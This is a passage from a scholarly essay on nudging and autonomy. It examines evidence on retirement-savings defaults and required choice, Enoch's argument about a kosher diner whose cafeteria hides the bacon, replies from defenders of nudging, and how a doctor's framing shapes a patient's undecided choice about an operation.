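Frame exogeneity is reasonable for age, pay and similar traits, which differed little between the two groups, but less so for length of service. Goldin and Reck's opt-in figure of 49.1 percent is close to what Madrian and Shea report for the earlier group after 15 to 27 months. Using the 37 percent from the comparison at equal service instead makes little difference to the share of consistent choosers who prefer to enroll, which becomes about 73 percent, but it raises the share who follow the default from 37 to 49 percent. Someone who takes 18 months to sign up counts as a follower of the default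 after one year and as a consistent saver after two. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among other employees in an opt-in plan reaching about 80 percent by the twentieth month, so the default in a plan like that could account for the choices of at most a fifth of employees by then.

Frame separability would fail if employees took the default as advice and changed their minds about saving. Goldin and Reck doubt that they did, because employees whom the company had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate. But Madrian and Shea found that, among these employees, those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to put all their money in the default fund than those who had joined earlier. The default seems to have worked as advice about where to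 invest, if not about how much to save.

The consistency principle is the assumption that matters most for the preference-protection standard. An employee who gives too much weight to spending now (present bias) might refuse to save under either default and regret it at seventy. Goldin and Reck accept that their method would count her mistake as a preference. Their 77.7 percent therefore reflects what consistent choosers want once the effect of the default is removed. Because other errors may remain, it is closer to a measure of initial preferences than of ideal ones.

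Goldin and Reck estimate that most consistent choosers under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred to stay out of the plan. It is hard to tell whether this preference was a mistake. Present bias could explain it, but so could a sensible calculation, because employees could keep the company's contributions only after two years of service, and many young, low-paid employees left sooner. The share of each group of employees that preferred to enroll closely tracked the share still at the company after two years, which Goldin and Reck find reassuring. This is good evidence that the groups differed for sensible reasons, but it cannot show that any particular employee had thought about when she would leave.

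### The employees who follow the default

Changing the default changes the choices of the 37 percent who follow it, so their preferences matter most in deciding which default to use. Those preferences are also the hardest to infer. Applying the 77.7 percent figure to this group requires a fifth assumption, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence, that people's susceptibility to the default is unrelated to their preferences. Under the first four assumptions alone, the share of all employees who prefer to be in the plan could be anywhere from 49.1 percent (if none of the default's followers want to enroll) to 85.9 percent (if all of them do).

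Consistency independence is probably false. Employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. This suggests that people who follow the default are less keen to save than people who don't. Goldin and Reck try two other ways of estimating the preferences of those who follow the default. If they want the same as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, 71 percent of them prefer to enroll, as do 75 percent of all employees. If people instead depart from the default only when enough is at stake for them, the figures are 56 percent and 69 percent.

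We can estimate from these numbers that automatic enrollment would put about 11 to 16 percent of all employees in a plan they would rather not be in, while an opt-in plan would leave out about 21 to 26 percent who would rather be in. By this count automatic enrollment protects preferences better, but the count treats all mistakes as equally bad. A low-paid employee who needs the money for rent may lose more from being in the plan than a better-paid colleague loses by joining a year late. Automatic enrollment also raised participation most among the low-paid, whose wish to save is the least certain.

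Under automatic enrollment, about 43 percent of participants (36.8 out of 85.9) are in the plan because of the default, and the rest would have joined anyway. Under the opt-in plan, about 72 percent of those who are not saving (36.8 out of 50.9) are out because of the default. The default determines whether the same employees save under either plan, so the objection that automatic enrollment makes the decision for them also applies to the opt-in plan. A critic could reply that deducting money from someone's pay without asking her is worse than leaving it alone. That may be right, but it is an argument about who may control her money, and neither default gets her to think about retirement.

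### Whether the default makes employees better off

Welfare depends on how much people gain or lose as well as on how many get what they want. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) list four possible reasons why people stay with a default: opting out takes effort, they procrastinate, they are inattentive, or they start from the default rate and adjust too little. The welfare implications depend on the reason. If opting out is a real burden, an employee who stays at 3 percent may be right to avoid it, and a planner should include that burden when measuring welfare. If she never noticed the deduction, her staying does not show whether she wanted to avoid the effort or whether 3 percent suits her.

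Bernheim and colleagues built models with realistic numbers for each explanation. They found that the best default and the size of its benefits depend on which explanation is correct and on which of a person's choices we accept as evidence of her welfare. Even so, they see fairly robust reasons to set the default at either zero or the highest contribution rate that the employer will match. If the employer matches contributions up to 6 percent, a default of 3 percent fits neither recommendation. A default of zero can have the advantage of leaving employees dissatisfied enough to make a decision, whereas a tolerable default lets them put it off.

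Enrollment also matters less for retirement than participation rates suggest. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly contribution increases, or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared about 62,000 employees who joined in the year after the change with about 56,000 who joined in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the savings that remained after she left the firm and withdrew money. They assumed that she would behave the same way at every later job and that her later employers would have similar plans.

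On this measure, automatic enrollment alone raised saving by 0.6 percent of income, adding yearly increases to it raised saving by another 0.2 percent, and introducing both at once raised it by 0.8 percent. Across all nine firms the average was 0.6 percent. A calculation based on first-year contributions, with earlier and more optimistic estimates of how many people accept the yearly increases, gives 2.6 percent. Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the difference:

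- Employees whom the firm did not enroll automatically joined later or raised their contributions faster, and so partly caught up.
- In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first yearly increase, and 29 percent the third.
- Many left before they were entitled to keep the employer's contributions.
- On leaving a firm, employees took 42 percent of their balances in cash.

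Choi and colleagues found little difference in cash withdrawals between the two groups at the same account balance, so the withdrawals don't prove that people never wanted to save. Employees under automatic policies withdrew a larger share on average mainly because more of them left with small balances, which people are more likely to cash out. An employer could also close an account of less than $1,000 and send the employee a check without asking her.

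Nine firms are a small sample, and Choi and colleagues warn that the average effect elsewhere could be quite different. Still, their results weaken both the case for automatic enrollment and the case against it. If employees would, on reflection, want a comfortable retirement, saving an extra 0.6 percent of income a year helps them only a little. But if many of them would have caught up on their own, the default had more effect on when they started saving than on whether they saved. U.S. federal law now requires most 401(k) plans that employers set up after December 29, 2022 to enroll employees automatically and raise their contributions over time. This requirement took effect in 2025.

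### Requiring a choice

An employer can also set no default and require every employee to decide. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a large financial services company that did this almost by accident. Until November 1997, new full-time employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k), and they had to return it even if they did not. The company had no real penalty for ignoring the form and treated silence as a refusal, but it did not advertise this. Only 5 percent of employees failed to return the form, probably because it came in a packet with legally required tax and employment forms and the human resources department sent reminders.

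The company then moved to a telephone system for convenience and told new employees to call if they wanted to enroll. This turned the required choice into an ordinary opt-in plan. Carroll and colleagues compared employees hired in the first seven months of 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998. The required choice had raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points. Three months after starting, employees who had to choose were saving at rates that employees under the opt-in plan took up to 30 months to reach.

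The change from paper to telephone may have had its own effect, which Carroll and colleagues have no data to separate from the effect of requiring a choice. Other changes made at the same time, such as allowing loans from the account, made the plan more attractive to the later group, so the researchers consider 28 points a lower bound. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrollment raised participation by 49 points among employees with equal lengths of service. If employees at the two companies were alike, somewhat more than half of the people automatic enrollment brings in would also join if they had to choose. The comparison is rough because the firms and their plans differ, but it fits Goldin and Reck's estimate that 56 to 71 percent of the people who follow the default would prefer to enroll.

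A required choice does not guarantee deliberation. A new employee with a stack of forms can tick a box as thoughtlessly as the woman with the food app taps the first salad. But the savings rates are some evidence that most employees gave the choice more thought, since on average they chose in their first weeks roughly what similar colleagues arrived at after two and a half years. The deadline seems to have reduced delay more than deliberation.

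Carroll and colleagues judge each arrangement by how well it serves the interests employees would have without present bias, which is a version of the ideal-preference standard. They do not defend the required choice by arguing that deciding for oneself is valuable. In their model, a required choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and the right savings rate varies widely among them, as it does between a young single parent who is short of cash and an older employee with nothing saved. A default is better when nearly everyone should do the same thing, or when employees know too little about finance to choose well. Someone who values deliberation for its own sake would have a reason to require a choice even when the model favors a default, though perhaps not a decisive one if employees would choose badly.

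### Training people to decide

A boost is training or another aid that improves a person's ability to decide, such as a seminar on how a 401(k) works or a simple rule for comparing fees. It leaves the default as it is and tries to make people less dependent on it. Madrian and Shea cite two 1996 studies of financial education at work. In one, employees with access to it were 11.8 percentage points more likely to participate in a 401(k), and in the other, participation was 8.2 points higher. Madrian and Shea expect automatic enrollment to raise participation across the whole company by 25 points in the long run, and conclude that it works much better than education. Education may also account for only part of the differences in the two studies, because firms that offer seminars may attract people who already like to save.

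Participation is the wrong measure of a boost, however. If an employee attends the seminar, realizes that she will leave before she can keep the employer's contributions, and decides to pay off her credit card instead, the seminar has worked, even though a study that counts enrollments would record a failure.

Goldin and Reck suggest that such aids would be better used to find out what followers of the default want. An employer could offer counseling to some employees at random and see how many stop following the default, and in which direction. They illustrate this with invented figures for customers who decide whether a company may use their data. Without help, 40 percent give permission when they have to opt in and 35 percent refuse when they have to opt out, so 75 percent choose consistently. With help, the figures are 45 and 50 percent, so 95 percent do. Of the additional 20 percent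 who choose consistently with help, only 5 points, or a quarter, want to share their data, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent without it. In this example, anyone who assumed that the default's followers were like everyone else would have greatly overestimated how many of them wanted to share their data.

The calculation works only if the help changes how people decide and not what they prefer. A seminar that persuades a skeptic to start saving changes her preferences, which makes the estimate unreliable. Like the warnings that changed Jonathan's mind about phoning while driving, the seminar also violates a standard that protects initial preferences, even if she weighed the reasons she heard.

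### Three employees and the cost of deciding

The four designs have different effects on Edna, on a colleague who expects to leave within the year and has good reason to keep her money, and on a third employee who has never thought about pensions and does not know what a mutual fund is.

An opt-in plan fails Edna on all three questions. She wants to save and would want to if she were fully informed, but she has not joined, and her own conclusion that she should join does not explain why. Her colleague gets what she initially and ideally wants, but if she never opened the enrollment packet, her deliberation played no part in that outcome.

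Automatic enrollment reverses the results on preferences. It protects Edna's preferences and overrides her colleague's if the colleague does nothing. The question about deliberation is harder to answer in Edna's case, because she did deliberate and the default carries out her conclusion. But the default is like an alarm clock someone else set, since her employer would have enrolled her whatever she concluded. On Enoch's test, an adequate explanation of why she is saving has to mention the default. He would therefore see a shortfall in her autonomy, and a stronger default would make it larger.

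A required choice serves both Edna and her colleague. Each has a preference that she would keep on reflection, and a form with a deadline makes her act on it. A seminar alone would help Edna less, because she already knows that she should join and would still have to sign up. It could, however, help her colleague check that leaving the money in her paycheck makes sense.

The third employee is the difficult case because she has no initial preference to protect. Under either default, she will probably stay where the employer puts her. If she has to choose within 30 days, she may guess. A seminar could teach her enough to decide for herself, but it would take time she may prefer to spend on her new job or her children. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a required choice can force people to struggle, at an inconvenient moment, with a decision they are not qualified to make, and that some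 would like a well-meaning third party to decide for them. Choi and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment by Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch suggesting that good defaults free people to concentrate on other tasks, which supports Sunstein's point about attention.

Sunstein's distinction between making a choice and choosing whether to make it suggests a compromise. The form could include a third box, next to "yes" and "no", for employees who want the company to enroll them on its standard terms. An employee who ticks it lets someone else set her savings rate, but she has decided to do so, whereas under a default she doesn't have to decide anything. The company would still have to choose the terms with care. The company that Madrian and Shea studied chose 3 percent of pay in a money market fund, a combination that hardly any of its earlier employees had picked.

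## A diner who wants to keep kosher

Enoch, a philosopher, built his 2024 paper on nudging around a diner who, like Edna, has made up his mind but has trouble acting on his decision. Keeping kosher, which rules out pork, matters a great deal to the diner, but he is weak-willed around bacon. He eats lunch every day in a cafeteria that serves it. The owner knows that people tend to take what is at eye level, so he always puts the bacon higher or lower, and the diner doesn't take any.

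The owner has fully met the preference-protection standard. The diner wanted to keep kosher before he walked in, and he would still want to if he were fully informed and clear-headed. The owner doesn't have to imagine what a perfect reasoner would choose, as Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director did, because the diner is already committed to keeping kosher. Enoch nevertheless thinks the diner's choice is less autonomous than it could have been.

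### Control and commitment

Enoch had already distinguished sovereignty from non-alienation in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. He now illustrates the difference with a dessert. Suppose a man is on a diet for the sake of his health, his family and the work he still wants to do, but he gives in and eats a rich dessert. Nobody forces him, so he has the final say (sovereignty), but he lacks non-alienation because he acts against his deep commitments. Now suppose his son, who knows him well, takes the dessert away despite his protests. The outcome fits the father's commitments better, but he no longer has the final say. Each version seems to involve some loss of autonomy, and Enoch concludes that a full account needs both values.

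The kosher diner has the final say over his lunch, since he can still take the bacon by looking down a little, and he acts on his commitment to keep kosher. The owner has not threatened him, removed an option or lied to him. Enoch suggests that the connection between these two values is missing, because having the final say is not why the diner keeps his commitment. Four versions of the lunch show how this can happen.

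| What happens at lunch | Does he have the final say? | Does he act on his commitment? | Does he act on it because he had the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bacon is at eye level, and he takes it | Yes | No | No |
| The owner takes the bacon off the shelves | No | Yes | No |
| The owner keeps the bacon out of his line of sight, and he doesn't take it | Yes | Yes | At most in part |
| The bacon is at eye level, and he resists it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

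### The archer and the stopped clock

Philosophers who study knowledge have a standard example of this kind of connection, which Enoch traces to Ernest Sosa. A skilled archer shoots at a target. One gust of wind blows her arrow off course and a second blows it back, so that it hits the bullseye. The hit was a fluke, even though she is skilled. It would be a full achievement only if she had hit the bullseye because of her skill.

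Many philosophers think knowledge works the same way. Suppose someone looks at a clock that has always been reliable and believes it is three o'clock because the clock shows three. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she had good reason for it, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made the problem famous. One response, virtue epistemology, holds that a person has knowledge when she reaches the truth because she used her intellectual abilities well. This would also explain why knowledge seems more valuable than a belief that happens to be true.

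Enoch gives autonomy the same structure. Acting on one's commitments corresponds to hitting the bullseye, and having the final say corresponds to the archer's skill. The cafeteria owner plays the part of the second gust of wind. Enoch acknowledges that virtue epistemology has serious critics, but he needs only the general pattern, which also fits a mechanic who fixes a car through skill rather than luck.

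The comparison is inexact in one respect, because an archer's skill makes a hit likely, whereas having the final say does not make the diner likely to resist bacon. When he does resist, Enoch explains it by saying that it was his choice and he keeps kosher, perhaps adding that he showed strength of will. The diner's commitment and self-control therefore explain at least as much as his having the final say. He also doesn't have to deliberate. If he has kept kosher all his life, he may walk past the bacon without a thought, and "he keeps kosher" would still be a good explanation. Enoch's view is close to deliberation-based autonomy, but its test is whether the result came from the diner, and weighing reasons is only one way for that to happen.

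### Why success is necessary but not sufficient

A defender of success-based autonomy can attribute any unease about most examples of nudging to doubt about what the person really wanted. Gretchen had no commitment about lunch, and the partner who agreed to a vacation after a good dinner might have preferred another destination beforehand. There is no such doubt about the kosher diner, whose commitment is deep and his own. The owner helps him keep it, and he remains free to ignore that help. If autonomy only required ending up with what one is deeply committed to, he would be just as autonomous on a day when he never notices the bacon as on a day when he sees it and resists. Anyone who thinks his autonomy differs between the two days has to accept that success is not sufficient for autonomy.

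Enoch still considers success part of autonomy. The man who gives in to dessert is also less autonomous than he might be because of what he chose, even though nobody interfered with him. Enoch thinks that any conception of autonomy that left this out would be deeply flawed.

A defender of success could reply that this describes the diner's aims too narrowly. Perhaps he wants to resist temptation as part of his religious life, not merely to avoid eating bacon. If so, the owner has frustrated one of his aims, and success explains the shortfall after all. This is probably true of some diners. It isn't true of a diner who cares only about what he eats and would be delighted to hear of the owner's help, but it is also less obvious that such a diner has lost anything worth having. Enoch allows for this in a footnote, where he says that he has no settled view on whether every instance of autonomy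 is valuable, and that it might not be for people who don't care about their own.

One objection is that if resisting bacon is better than never noticing it, perhaps the owner should put it in front of the diner, so that the diner can take full credit for refusing. Enoch replies that autonomy is usually a by-product of aiming at other things. He compares this to archery, where an archer should try to hit the bullseye, and it would be perverse of her to accept a lower chance of hitting it just to make a hit more of an achievement. He adds that even if the owner has some reason to challenge the diner, other reasons may outweigh it, including reasons that come from the diner's autonomy.

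### What counts as an explanation

The argument depends on what "because" means. Enoch means that the diner's sovereignty should *explain* why he kept his commitment, not just be among the causes, which include the position of the bacon, whoever put it there, and the fact that his parents met 55 years ago. What makes a good explanation depends on the context. When a barn burns down, we mention the match and take the oxygen for granted. In a workshop where sparks are routine and a machine is supposed to keep oxygen out, we would mention the machine's failure, though both fires needed a spark and oxygen. Similarly, someone who asks why the diner didn't take the bacon doesn't need to know how his parents met, but would want to know that the owner had tried to keep him from seeing the bacon.

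Several factors can jointly explain a choice, so Enoch can treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The more of a choice a nudge explains, the less autonomous the choice is, so a cafeteria layout with a weak effect reduces autonomy less than a strong savings default. He imagines an employer who gives her staff good reasons to save more, but speaks in a deep voice because she thinks people trust deep voices. If they save more, she has partly persuaded them and partly nudged them. The same is true of a department chair who wins over a dean with an attractive presentation. On this view, people's choices are often autonomous but rarely as autonomous as they could be.

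Research on eye-level placement describes the behavior of many customers, so we cannot use it to determine whether this diner would have resisted bacon in plain view. Enoch suggests that the nudge may then deprive him of an achievement that anyone could know about, and that this may be enough to make the nudge part of a good explanation. This seems hasty, because the diner may be like the employees who would have joined their retirement plan without automatic enrollment. If so, the owner's help made no difference, and his choice was as much his own as it would have been without it, even if nobody can prove this.

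### The owner's intention

Suppose the bacon is on a low shelf only because the refrigerator is there. The diner sees and does the same things as before, yet Enoch thinks this arrangement does not offend against the diner's autonomy as the nudge does. An explanation of why the diner didn't take the bacon would have to mention an owner who was trying to stop him, but could usually leave out the refrigerator.

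Enoch can therefore answer those who defend nudging by arguing that no arrangement is neutral. Nudges can still differ from other influences because someone intends them to steer people. But he does not treat intention as essential. An accidental layout might reduce autonomy a little, and he leaves open whether there are "structural" nudges, which belong to a social structure rather than to any particular person.

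Engelen and Nys doubt that a nudger's intention undermines anyone's ability to set his own ends, since the same psychological mechanisms operate whether or not the nudge is intended. They seem right about the diner's abilities. The owner's intention does change his relation to the diner, and Enoch may agree, since he thinks intention is distinctive partly because autonomy is itself partly relational. An intention is also harder to isolate in a real cafeteria than in the example. Once an owner has learned that customers take what they see first, he knows whom he is helping and whom he is tempting wherever he puts the bacon. If he leaves it by the refrigerator partly because of that effect, it is unclear how much of the explanation lies in his intention.

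### Hausman and Welch's earlier diagnosis

In 2010, Hausman and Welch had argued that the problem concerns people's control over their own evaluation and deliberation. Collins quotes their thought experiment, in which subliminal messages work very well and a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" during prime-time television. Hausman and Welch think this might threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. The driver dislikes the law but chooses to obey it, while the viewer brushes his teeth without making a comparable choice.

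They allow for milder cases. If nobody can avoid shaping a choice, shaping it must be permissible. It also matters whether a nudge distorts a person's reasoning more than the flaws that would have affected it anyway. But they still see an important difference when the shaping is deliberate, because it "imposes the will of one agent on another".

The kosher diner doesn't fit this diagnosis well. Hausman and Welch object that someone who exploits flaws in people's judgment aims to substitute his own judgment for theirs, but here the owner is acting on the diner's judgment. Their point about deliberation applies better, since the diner can't consider bacon he never sees. But that point concerns only how he chose, while Enoch's diagnosis also explains why it matters that the result comes from the way he chose.

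Enoch also denies that a nudge must exploit a weakness. The partner who is more accommodating after dinner may usually be too stubborn, and a good meal may make her reason better. Waiting until after dinner to ask her may still reduce her autonomy, because the timing helps explain her answer.

Enoch also rejects the idea, which he finds in Hausman and Welch, that a nudge transfers authorship of the action from the person nudged to the nudger. An action can have more than one author, and one person's authorship need not diminish another's, as when two people write a song together. If structural nudges exist, they involve no other author. For Enoch, the important question is whether the diner's own control explains his success, not whether someone else was involved.

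In one case, however, Enoch needs something like Hausman and Welch's view. Suppose the diner is about to take a stew but puts it back when the owner tells him it contains bacon. A good explanation of his choice would probably mention what the owner said, so the owner seems to have reduced his autonomy, which is absurd. Enoch answers that the information belongs in the explanation but the way the owner delivered it does not. He adds that information feeds into the diner's reasoning, while a nudge arguably bypasses it, and he admits that this is a different condition from the one he has been defending.

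This admission matters more than he suggests. If what explains a choice is not enough to distinguish informing someone from nudging him, then nudging must be wrong partly because of its effect on his reasoning, as Hausman and Welch thought. Enoch's claim about all nudges then also depends on whether they bypass reasoning, which some philosophers deny even for defaults and framing.

### Signs, self-nudges and advertising

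Enoch claims that every effective nudge reduces autonomy to some extent, apart from rare contexts in which everyone takes the nudging for granted. He tests this on nudges that seem harmless, such as those in a cafeteria where a sign at the door welcomes customers to "the nudging cafeteria" and explains that the salads are at eye level, the plates are smaller than usual, and the fries are just below for anyone who wants them. He cites Hendrik Bruns and colleagues for the claim that nudges can work even when people know about them. The nudges in this cafeteria reduce autonomy less, because a customer's decision to go in helps explain why he ate a salad, but Enoch thinks he would be somewhat more autonomous if he chose the salad for the right reasons without any nudging. The size of the reduction must also depend on the alternatives, since the decision to go in explains very little if this is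 the only place to eat in the building.

Enoch's example of a self-nudge is a man who brings chocolate to work and leaves it in the department office, away from his desk. Enoch says it would be a fuller achievement to keep the chocolate nearby and eat it in moderation. That is true of self-control but less convincing as a claim about autonomy. The man ate so little chocolate because he had put it down the hall to stop himself. His own decision and commitment are central to that explanation, so it is hard to see what is missing by Enoch's own test. Engelen and Nys see nothing especially worrying in relying on well-designed choice environments, much as we already leave parts of our decisions to technology and other people.

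People can also buy a nudge. Ivanković and Engelen (2023), in *Market nudges and autonomy*, give the example of an activity tracker that gets its wearer to exercise, and they see nothing wrong with selling one to an informed customer who consents. They are much more worried about the nudges that companies use to sell everything else. For example, Dan Ariely offered 100 students a web-only subscription to *The Economist* for $59 or a print and web subscription for $125, and 32 chose the combined subscription. When he added a print-only subscription for $125, which hardly anyone wanted, 84 chose the combined one. Ivanković and Engelen argue that companies' nudges threaten autonomy more than a government's do, because companies use so many at once and have no obligation to serve people's interests.

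A government might use a nudge to cancel the effect of an advertisement. Enoch reads Hausman and Welch as saying that this doesn't offend against autonomy. He disagrees, because the government could instead expose the advertiser's methods and explain how to avoid their effect, which would respect its citizens more fully. Comparing the nudge with an explanation is right if the explanation would work. If shoppers would forget it by the time they reached the shelves, the realistic alternative is the advertiser's nudge alone, and they may have more control with both nudges than with that one. Enoch can accept this, since he allows that a nudge may promote someone's autonomy on balance and still fall short of the ideal.

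### Replies from defenders of nudging

Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, answers the charge that nudging threatens agency mainly by arguing that people can still choose otherwise and that they always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. The numbering of television stations, for example, makes people more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, observes that nature and the weather nudge people too, and concludes that objecting to nudging as such is pointless. He also thinks that many nudges promote agency by making life easier to navigate.

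These replies predate Enoch's argument and do not answer it. Enoch agrees that the diner can choose otherwise, that the nudge helps him reach his goal, and that the bacon has to be put somewhere. He objects that the diner can have control and succeed without the two being connected.

Sunstein has a better point when he warns that abstraction can mislead, and that an objection to defaults may not apply to reminders. He reports a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States, in which 83 percent of Swedes and 76 percent of Americans accepted a company cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level and sweets behind the counter. But only 43 percent of Americans favored making people organ donors by default, and 46 percent favored adding a climate fee to the price of a flight unless the traveler declined it. Sunstein suspects that people object when a choice architect uses their inertia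 or inattention against them. The results do not count against Enoch, who can agree that a cafeteria's layout is acceptable and still think it falls short of an ideal.

Mills (2015), in *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture*, offers a more detailed defense. He asks whether nudging makes people act heteronomously, by which he means from motives that override or subvert their own will. He argues that a nudge poses no threat to autonomy if it meets four conditions:

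- It serves ends that the person has authentically adopted as her own.
- She can avoid it at negligible cost.
- The choice architect can justify it publicly to the people it affects.
- It is transparent.

For the last condition, Mills uses a distinction from Bovens's *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008). A person may know that an institution uses a certain type of nudge without knowing where she will encounter it, or know that someone has designed a particular choice without knowing how. Mills thinks people can avoid a nudge most easily when it is transparent in both ways.

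Riccardo Rebonato objects that no nudge can be both effective and avoidable, because a right to opt out means little to people whose inertia stops them from using it. Mills replies that the two conflict only when a nudge works against what the person wants. His reply fits the kosher diner, who has no settled wish to escape the owner's help.

An owner who moves the bacon without telling anyone fails the transparency condition. If he puts up a sign and can justify the layout to his customers, he meets all four conditions, and Mills would see no threat to autonomy. Enoch would still see a shortfall in autonomy, because the nudge can serve the diner's ends and leave him in control even though his control doesn't explain what he orders. Mills also recommends defaults that people can personalize, which could reduce this shortfall. For example, a food app could let the diner hide every dish that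 contains pork. If he then ordered something else, his own decision to change the setting would be a large part of the explanation.

Engelen and Nys discuss a weak-willed vegetarian who would take meat if it were prominent. A cafeteria nudges her toward a vegetarian dish. They conclude that the nudge respects her autonomy, because she has set her own end, and promotes her autocracy, because it helps her achieve that end. They would presumably say the same of the kosher diner. They object that a more demanding standard would imply that most everyday decisions are not autonomous. This objection is stronger against Hausman and Welch than against Enoch, who counts everyday decisions as autonomous to a considerable degree. But if nearly every decision falls short of Enoch's ideal, a cafeteria owner gets little guidance from knowing that a nudge does too.

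Engelen and Nys would ask instead whether a person stays within the "perimeters" of her autonomy, the limits that her values and commitments set on her choices. The diner's commitment rules out bacon but not soup or fish, so a layout that leads him to choose soup over fish leaves his autonomy intact. Engelen and Nys expect that nudges will rarely push people outside their perimeters. A supermarket's marketing may get a vegetarian to buy all sorts of things, but probably not lamb chops. This is plausible for people with firm habits, but Engelen and Nys also describe a weak-willed vegetarian who takes meat when it is prominent, and the kosher diner might do the same with bacon. For such people, the layout can determine whether they stay within their perimeters.

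A layout also affects everyone else in the line. Engelen and Nys think the most serious worry about nudging is that it helps some people achieve their ends while influencing which ends others adopt. A customer who has not decided on lunch may never consider a bacon sandwich because the owner has hidden the bacon for the diner's sake. Engelen and Nys reply that some layout would have shaped an undecided customer's choice anyway. Enoch has more difficulty with such customers because they have no relevant commitment for their control to serve. He says the nudge would have broken the connection if they had cared about the choice, and that the offense is trivial when the choice is. It seems simpler to say that these customers have lost nothing of the kind he describes.

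### When nudging is wrong

Reducing someone's autonomy does not necessarily wrong them, so Enoch needs a separate account of when people should not nudge, which he only sketches. People do not owe everyone perfectly autonomous interactions. A nudge is wrong when the relationship includes a duty not to reduce the other person's autonomy in that way and to that extent. Partners planning a vacation usually owe it to each other not to bypass each other's reasoning entirely, but one may smile when raising the subject, even if smiling helps persuade the other.

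Even a nudge that breaches such a duty is only pro tanto wrong, meaning there is a moral objection to it that other considerations might outweigh. Enoch thinks self-nudges are typically not wrong even in this sense, and neither are many nudges that people know about and consent to. Whether a government wrongs its citizens by nudging them depends on whether it owes them treatment that nudging falls short of, and Enoch does not say when governments owe this.

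On this account, the cafeteria owner has probably done nothing wrong if he owes his customers only decent food and honest answers about what is in it. A friend who eats with the diner every day may owe him more. If she kept steering him away from the bacon, he could reasonably ask why she had never talked to him about it. A doctor who asks a patient to consent to an operation probably owes more than either, because the decision has to be the patient's own.

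## A doctor's framing of an operation

Unlike the kosher diner, a patient deciding about an operation often does not know beforehand what he wants, and may form a preference only while the doctor is explaining the options. In Sunstein's example, Thomas has a serious illness and has read about an operation online but cannot decide whether to have it. His doctor advises him to have it, emphasizing how much he has to lose if he does not, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises him against it, emphasizing how much he has to lose if he goes ahead, and Thomas accepts that advice instead. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be happy with his decision in either world.

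Parmer describes a similar conversation from the surgeon's side. A surgeon wants to remove a cancerous growth from a patient's throat. Whether or not she succeeds, he will have a painful recovery and need a feeding tube into his stomach for a long time. She suspects he will give these burdens too much weight and refuse. She could tell him that four out of five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years after the surgery, or that one in five still has cancer. She would tell him about the tube either way.

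Raskoff (2022) notes in *Nudges and hard choices* that patients are significantly less likely to agree to an operation described as having a 10 percent chance of failure than to one described as having a 90 percent chance of success, although the two descriptions are logically equivalent. Parmer's example isolates this effect better than Sunstein's. In Sunstein's example, Thomas's doctor also gives him advice, and following a doctor's advice is often sensible.

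### Why neither version of the standard helps

Thomas arrives undecided about the operation, so he has no initial preference for the doctor to protect. *Nudging to donate organs* explains what such a preference would require, using the example of Alice, who wants to donate her organs because it would save lives but also wants not to because of a religious belief. These are partial preferences. A nudge can make Alice better off as judged by herself only if it matches her total preference, which depends on how she trades the two values off against each other, and she must have that total preference before the nudge. Thomas has partial preferences for the benefits of the operation and against its risks, but he has not yet traded them off.

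His ideal preference may not help either. If he were fully informed and clear-headed, he would see that a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of failure are the same odds, so the wording would lose much of its influence. But he could know the odds and still not know how much risk a longer life is worth. If his values leave that open, he could accept or refuse the operation without making a mistake. Like SuperReasoner in front of the cake, he could then form more than one ideal preference, and the doctor's emphasis would help determine which.

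Sunstein thinks it highly relevant whether people believe, after a nudge, that it led to an outcome they approve of. Thomas would approve of either outcome, so his doctor would have to inquire directly into his welfare, which Sunstein accepts in such cases. Sunstein also suggests finding out what informed people usually pick when they choose actively. That may be good enough for another of his examples, a woman who would be content with whichever health insurance plan she got by default. It is less helpful to a surgeon. Even if most informed patients accept the operation, the surgeon still does not know whether to steer toward it a patient who minds a feeding tube more than most people do.

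Sugden objects that Thomas's satisfaction depends on context just as his choice did. When Thomas agrees to the operation, he is thinking about it in the terms his doctor used, so of course he thinks he is right. If he looks at a medical website shortly before the operation and it presents the operation the opposite way, he may wish he had refused. Sunstein assumes that Thomas's judgment becomes stable once the doctor has nudged him, and Sugden sees no basis for that assumption.

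Even satisfaction that lasts for years can be poor evidence that someone was steered well. *Abortion Restrictions and Formative Autonomy* (Raskoff 2024) cites the Turnaway Study, which followed nearly 1,000 women who sought abortions at 30 American clinics. Some had abortions, while others were turned away because they were just past the time limit. Five years later, 95 percent of the women in each group did not regret what had happened. Yet the women turned away had been denied what they clearly preferred beforehand, and they were more likely to be in financial distress and to stay with an abusive partner. If most people come to accept even an outcome like that, Thomas's later contentment is very weak evidence that his doctor steered him well.

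### Incomplete preferences and formative autonomy

Raskoff thinks many medical decisions are like Thomas's. Standard models of choice assume that preferences are complete, so that for any two options *A* and *B*, a person prefers *A*, prefers *B*, or is indifferent because she finds them exactly equally good. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Raskoff calls a choice "hard" when none of these is true. The person prefers *A* in some respects and *B* in others, and has no settled way to weigh these respects against each other.

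Chang's test for telling a hard choice from indifference is to improve one option slightly. If Thomas is indifferent between having the operation and not having it, shortening the hospital stay by a day should make him prefer to have it. If it doesn't, he was not indifferent.

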